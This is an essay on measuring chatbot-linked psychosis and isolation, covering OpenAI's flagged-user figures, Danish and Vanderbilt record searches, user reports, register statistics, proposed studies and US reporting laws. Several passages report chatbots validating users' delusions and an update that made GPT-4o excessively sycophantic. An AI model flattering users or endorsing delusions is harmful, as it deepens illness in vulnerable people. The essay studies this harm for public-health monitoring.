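The false-positive rate is 1 minus the specificity. Suppose OpenAI's 0.07% is the share of users its system flagged, uncorrected for errors, and the system has a sensitivity of 90%. With a specificity of 99.99%, the true share would be 0.067%. With 99.95%, it would be 0.022%, and with 99.93%, it would be zero. OpenAI did not publish its error rates or say whether it had corrected for them. It acknowledged that it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of true cases, and that its later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones.

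When a company changes its classifier, it could run the old and new versions on the same week of conversations so that figures from before and after the change can be compared. It could also ask clinicians to rate a random sample of flagged and unflagged conversations without telling them which were which. The unflagged sample would have to be very large because missed cases would be rare in it.

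None of this would measure isolation. OpenAI's attachment category comes closest, since it includes signs that a user is attached to ChatGPT at the expense of relationships with people. But a company learns about those relationships only from what users write. Someone with many close relatives may never mention them while asking for help with a spreadsheet. The category also combines isolation with attachment, its possible cause, so it cannot show whether a user was isolated before becoming attached.

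### Searches of health records

An advantage of health records is that clinicians have examined the patients. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a study in which researchers searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region, written from September 2022 to June 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and likely misspellings. They found these words in the notes of 126 patients. For 38 of them, the notes suggested that chatbot use had harmed their mental health. Delusions were the most common problem, affecting 11 patients. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, such as for company or to understand their symptoms.

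Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched records from December 2022 to April 2026 at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Among 215,712 patients, they found 73 who had a psychotic disorder and a relevant mention of AI in their notes. They rated 28 of these as "AI psychosis", meaning that chatbot use had made psychosis worse. Another 17 had used AI in neutral ways, such as looking up recipes. The other 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use.

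The 28 patients with "AI psychosis" are 0.013% of the total, and the 11 Danish patients with delusions are 0.020%. Bergson and colleagues write that their Vanderbilt figure "converges" with OpenAI's 0.07%, but OpenAI's is five times as high. OpenAI's figure also counts users with possible symptoms in one week, whatever the cause, while the Vanderbilt figure covers more than three years and counts only patients whose clinicians linked their symptoms to a chatbot.

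Neither search provides a rate of harm among chatbot users, because nobody knows how many of the patients used chatbots. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* reports that roughly 25% to 50% of people in general surveys and samples of chatbot users have used chatbots for mental health, but that there are few estimates for patients. The 38 Danish cases would be about 0.28% of users if a quarter of the patients had used chatbots this way, and 0.14% if half had. Even with a correct denominator, the rate would miss harm to patients whose clinicians never learned about their chatbot use. *The Parallel Consultation* points out that some patients mention the chatbot but not what they told it. A doctor who hears only that a patient "uses ChatGPT" has no reason to suspect that it endorsed a delusion.

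The number of recorded cases also depends on how often clinicians ask. If they asked 5% of patients about chatbots one year and 20% the next, recorded cases could quadruple while the true number stayed the same. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish research, told Aarhus University that greater awareness among staff probably explains part of the rise in notes about chatbot harm. He also thinks the 38 cases are the "tip of the iceberg". Better recording can exaggerate an increase even while many cases go unrecorded.

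The psychiatrist John Torous expected a wave of patients after reading news reports about "AI psychosis", but it never came, according to Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026). This counts against a very large effect but doesn't rule out a rare one. At Vanderbilt, there was one recorded case for every 7,700 patients, so a psychiatrist with a few hundred patients would probably see none.

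### What the Vanderbilt cases suggest

Of the 28 patients with "AI psychosis", 17 (60.7%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 neutral users (17.6%). Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. This fits the psychosis-risk survey, in which young adults with early symptoms used AI more intensively and personally.

However, doctors may also look harder for a trigger when someone becomes psychotic for the first time. If a man has had schizophrenia for twenty years, his doctor may attribute a relapse to the illness or to missed medication and never ask about ChatGPT. More thorough interviews at the first episode should also turn up harmless uses, yet few of the neutral users were in a first episode. But a doctor looking for triggers has little reason to record harmless uses, such as asking a chatbot for recipes.

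A patient having a first psychotic episode could also have had earlier psychiatric problems. Of the 28 patients, 25 had taken psychiatric medication and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital. The researchers judged that a chatbot had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases, and that it had amplified existing symptoms in 18. If those ratings are right, a count of new diagnoses would miss much of the harm, because a patient who relapses or takes longer to recover is not a new diagnosis. Monitoring should therefore include readmissions and time in hospital.

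The timing of the cases is weak evidence that GPT-4o increased harm. Clinicians recorded 24 of the 28 harmful interactions after OpenAI released the model in May 2024. That period makes up about 57% of the study, so an even spread would have put about 16 cases in it. Chatbot use and clinicians' awareness were also growing, and either could account for the other eight.

The published tables include age, sex, ethnicity and psychiatric history, but no measure of isolation. Researchers could go back to the clinical notes to see who lived alone, but clinicians may be more likely to record that a patient has no friends when it seems relevant to the illness.

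### Reports from users and families

People can also report harm directly, much as patients report the side effects of a drug. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that the Human Line Project collected between August 2025 and February 2026. About half came from users and the rest from people who knew them. Clinicians found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of these the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs.

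Such reports can draw attention to a problem before anyone has designed a study of it, and they can come from people who never see a psychiatrist. They cannot show how common the problem is, since people with no complaint have no reason to fill in the form. They are also a poor guide to when harm began. In the 86 reports that gave a date, harm mostly began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, and ChatGPT gained memory across conversations. But the form opened in August, when harm from the previous few months would have been easiest to remember and most urgent to report.

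Isolation appears in 56.8% of the reports, but Morrin and colleagues list it as an outcome, so the figure does not show how many people were isolated before they used a chatbot. It also depends greatly on who was reporting. The published percentages imply that isolation appears in about 31% of users' own reports and 84% of reports by other people. The form for other people included a direct question about whether the user had withdrawn from real-world relationships, and a spouse may notice withdrawal more than the user does. It would be better to ask both the user and the other person how often the user saw friends a year before starting to use the chatbot.

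Researchers also need an agreed definition of a case. Two clinicians reading the same report agreed about 71% of the time on whether it described a delusion, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance. Au Yeung and colleagues recommend developing criteria that clinicians can apply consistently, and suggest that regulators such as the UK's medicines agency log chatbot-related harms as they log drug side effects.

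Databases of news stories are a poor substitute for population monitoring. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* records the whole Danish study as one incident, with an AI-generated explanation that chatbot use "directly led" to worse mental health. The Danish researchers emphasise that they did not establish this.

### Changes in national registers

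A register of diagnoses counts every new case of psychosis, whatever the cause, so it doesn't depend on clinicians mentioning chatbots. But a small effect is hard to distinguish from chance.

Suppose 25 people per 100,000 receive a first diagnosis each year. The yearly count will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about the square root of the expected count. The table compares this variation with a 5% rise in first diagnoses, for a region the size of Central Denmark and for a country of 6 million.

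| Invented example | 1.4 million people | 6 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cases a year | 350 | 1,500 |
| Standard deviation | 19 | 39 |
| Extra cases from a 5% rise | 17.5 | 75 |
| Size of the rise in standard deviations | 0.9 | 1.9 |

In the region, the rise is within ordinary chance variation for one year. In the country of 6 million, it is about two standard deviations, which is suggestive but easy to miss. Researchers would need one year of data from about 12 million people, or two years from the country, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% rise. These figures assume that they know the expected number exactly. If they estimated it from the previous year alone, chance would affect both years, and the country's rise would be only 1.4 standard deviations. Real counts also tend to vary more than this calculation allows, because clinics open and close and diagnostic habits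 change.

A 5% rise in total cases could reflect a serious risk to a minority. If 10% of people use chatbots heavily and this raises their risk by half, total cases will rise by 5%. If only 1% use them heavily, their risk would have to be six times as high to produce the same rise. A flat national trend therefore cannot rule out considerable harm to a small group.

An increase is easier to detect if researchers look only at the age group it affects. If half of the country's 1,500 cases occur in people under 30, and all 75 extra cases are among them, the rise in that group is 10%, or 2.7 standard deviations. Researchers should choose the age range before they see the results.

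### Interrupted time series and competing causes

Researchers often use an interrupted time series to test whether an event changed a trend. They fit a line to the monthly counts before the event and see whether later counts depart from it:

Cases = a + c(month) + d(after) + e(months since the event)

"After" is 0 before the event and 1 from then on, and the last term is zero until the event. The coefficient c is the trend before the event, d is any jump at the event, and e is any change in the slope afterward.

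The method works best when something changes for everyone on the same day, such as a ban on a drug. Chatbot use spread over several years, and the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 affected few people at first. An update to a popular model is a clearer event, because millions of users receive it at about the same time. But illness takes time to develop, and patients may wait months for a diagnosis, so even a sudden effect could appear in a register as a gradual rise.

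Other causes of psychosis may change during the same months. Stronger or more easily available cannabis, for example, could raise the number of cases among young adults, who are also the heaviest chatbot users. To separate the effects of cannabis and chatbots, researchers could compare regions where chatbot use grew at the same pace but cannabis laws did not change at the same time. They could also check whether emergency visits for cannabis rose before psychosis did. Migration can also change the number of cases, and a new early-treatment service can increase diagnoses by finding people sooner.

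Causes can also act together. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the diagnosis mentions only the substance. A register that coded the case by this diagnosis would not record the chatbot, and an analysis that excluded drug-related episodes would miss any contribution the chatbot had made.

Linking a register to a census can add information about isolation, such as whether a patient lives alone. In the country of 6 million, suppose that 500 of the 1,500 cases are normally among people who live alone. If all 75 extra cases occurred in this group, cases would rise by 15% among people who live alone and stay the same among everyone else. Researchers could probably detect that difference. If cases rose by 5% in both groups, there would be no moderation on a ratio scale. Anything between these extremes would be hard to detect in one year. The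 result would be only indirect evidence about chatbots, because the register would not record which patients had used one.

### Studies that would test moderation

The most practical design is a case-control study in clinics for first-episode psychosis. Researchers would recruit every new patient in several areas and controls of similar age from the same areas. They would ask all participants how many relatives and friends they had seen each month at a fixed time, such as two years before a patient's first symptoms. To test the belief-testing account, researchers would also ask participants whether anyone would have told them if they seemed wrong.

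Patients' memories can be unreliable, particularly if they have read about "AI psychosis" and are looking for an explanation. If patients agreed to share their dated chat logs, researchers could check how much they used a chatbot before their symptoms began. A relative or friend could confirm how much company a patient used to have, but the most isolated patients may have nobody to ask, so researchers should avoid excluding people without such a witness.

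The figures below are invented. Each odds ratio compares a group with connected people who use chatbots little or not at all.

| Invented example | Patients | Controls | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected, little or no use | 280 | 280 | 1 |
| Connected, heavy use | 60 | 40 | 1.5 |
| Isolated, little or no use | 120 | 60 | 2 |
| Isolated, heavy use | 80 | 20 | 4 |

Heavy use multiplies the odds of psychosis by 1.5 among connected people and by 2 among isolated people. The relative excess risk due to interaction (RERI) is 4 − 1.5 − 2 + 1 = 1.5. Isolation is therefore a moderator on both the multiplicative and additive scales, but a study of this size could not establish it on either. With the same proportions, a study would need about 2,250 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the additive interaction, and about 7,000 for the multiplicative one. A sample of 2,250 is realistic for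 an international study, since Jongsma and colleagues counted 2,774 first episodes in 17 areas.

Clinics could make such studies easier by asking every patient the same questions. Au Yeung and colleagues propose adding a "technological history" to psychiatric assessments, and Bergson and colleagues also favour routine questions about AI. A short version could cover which chatbot a patient uses, how often and for what, and how many people the patient saw before starting to use it. If clinicians asked everyone, changes in their awareness would affect the count much less.

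Repeated population surveys would cover the many people who never reach a clinic. Each survey should use the same questions to measure contact with people, loneliness, chatbot use and psychotic experiences, and should include non-users. A new random sample each year would show whether psychotic experiences were becoming more common among isolated users specifically. Following the same people over time would show who had been isolated before they began using chatbots. Detecting a modest difference between isolated and connected people could take around 70,000 participants even in a trial, so an annual survey of 10,000 would need at least seven years. The first and last participants would then have used very different chatbots.

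With users' consent, researchers could also link chat logs to health registers. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a planned study with Stanford University that will compare patients' logs with their mental health history and treatment records. The study could show whether changes in a conversation come before changes in symptoms. Because it covers people who are already ill, it will not show how often users become ill.

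A broader linkage would need an enormous number of volunteers. At 25 new cases per 100,000 people a year, 100,000 users would take about 90 years to produce 2,250 cases. People at high risk would probably also be scarce among the volunteers, as they were in the randomised trials. Recruiting patients at clinics and asking for their logs afterwards, as in the case-control study, would be more efficient.

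Companies could run a much larger test by choosing at random who receives a new model first during a gradual release, then comparing the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania in each group. If 0.07% of users normally show these signs, detecting a 10% difference would take about 2.4 million people per group, a small fraction of ChatGPT's users. Companies could also ask a random subset to volunteer information about their social ties beforehand, though testing whether isolation changes the effect would require many more people.

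Like the trials of warm and cold chatbots, this test would show only which model does more harm. It could also mislead if the new model changed what people wrote. A model that abruptly ended conversations about strange beliefs would reduce the number of flagged users without making anyone healthier. The company would therefore need to survey a sample from both groups about their health later, outside the chat.

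### Privacy and lonely users

Chat logs are unusually sensitive because they may contain sexual details, medical information and suicidal thoughts, as well as accounts of friends and relatives who never agreed to take part. Even with names removed, a conversation that describes a rare job in a small town could identify the user. Researchers could reduce the risk by analysing logs on a secure computer that does not let them copy the text, and by publishing only group totals. Totals can also identify people when numbers are small. The Danish researchers could not publish counts below five, so the exact number of patients with mania is unknown.

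A company could try to infer from conversations which users are lonely. It could use this information to offer them help, but could also abuse it to find the people who might pay most for an affectionate companion. Users might reasonably object even if the company had good intentions. Researchers usually don't need the company to make these inferences, because they can ask volunteers about their friends and relatives and keep the answers from the company.

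Monitoring to find people who need help is more intrusive than monitoring to count them, because someone has to act on each flag. With the error rates in the earlier example, 900 million weekly users would produce about 1.3 million flags a week, and 900,000 of them would be wrong. Human reviewers could not read them all. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that already could not keep up with disturbing conversations.

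OpenAI announced in February 2026 that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact, whom ChatGPT could notify if the user seemed to need support. This gives users some control, but it helps the most isolated users least, since they may have nobody to name. A company could let them choose a helpline or a local service instead. For users who do name someone, a false alarm about their mental health could damage one of the few relationships they have.

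### What companies must report

Existing laws mostly require companies to count responses to suicidal thoughts. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies that offer companion chatbots to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year from July 2027. They must give the number of times they referred users to a crisis service and describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. They may not include anything else, so the reports will not contain figures on psychosis, loneliness or isolation. The office will publish the data.

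Oregon and Washington have similar laws that take effect on January 1, 2027. Both require companies to publish the number of crisis referrals (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*). The California and Washington laws cover chatbots that can sustain a human-like relationship, which could include general assistants. Oregon's law is narrower and covers only chatbots that remember past conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotional topics and keep up a personal dialogue.

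The number of referrals is a poor measure of users' health. If a company reports 10,000 one year and 20,000 the next, more people may be in crisis, or the company may have more users or a more sensitive detector. One person who receives ten referrals may be counted ten times. A careful company could also look worse than one that rarely notices suicidal users. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier version of SB 243 would have required companies to report how often suicidal thoughts occurred and to undergo regular outside audits. The final law dropped both requirements. Reports would be more useful if they also included the number of users, the detector's error rates and the dates on which the company changed its model or detector.

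Newer laws focus on children. Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) reports that California passed a law in September 2026 requiring chatbot developers to publish yearly assessments of risks to children and submit to independent audits. New York's law, signed in October, creates a public website for complaints, which will have the same strengths and weaknesses as other voluntary reports. More laws may follow, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 bills on chatbots in US states this year. But data on children will reveal little about first-episode psychosis, which usually begins later.

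The laws may be more useful as natural experiments. From January 1, 2027, New York will ban a dozen "unsafe" features in companion chatbots' conversations with people under 18 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Xinhua lists building emotional dependency among them. California has passed limits on chatbot sessions as part of its child-safety measures (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). Researchers could compare changes in loneliness among New York teenagers under 18 with changes among the same age group in a state without such a law, and use New Yorkers aged 18 and 19 as a further check.

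If researchers had also recorded each teenager's friendships beforehand, they could test whether the ban affected isolated teenagers differently. A study like this would be far too small to detect an effect on psychosis, and teenagers who lie about their age would weaken the comparison. It would also need a survey from before the New York law takes effect in January.
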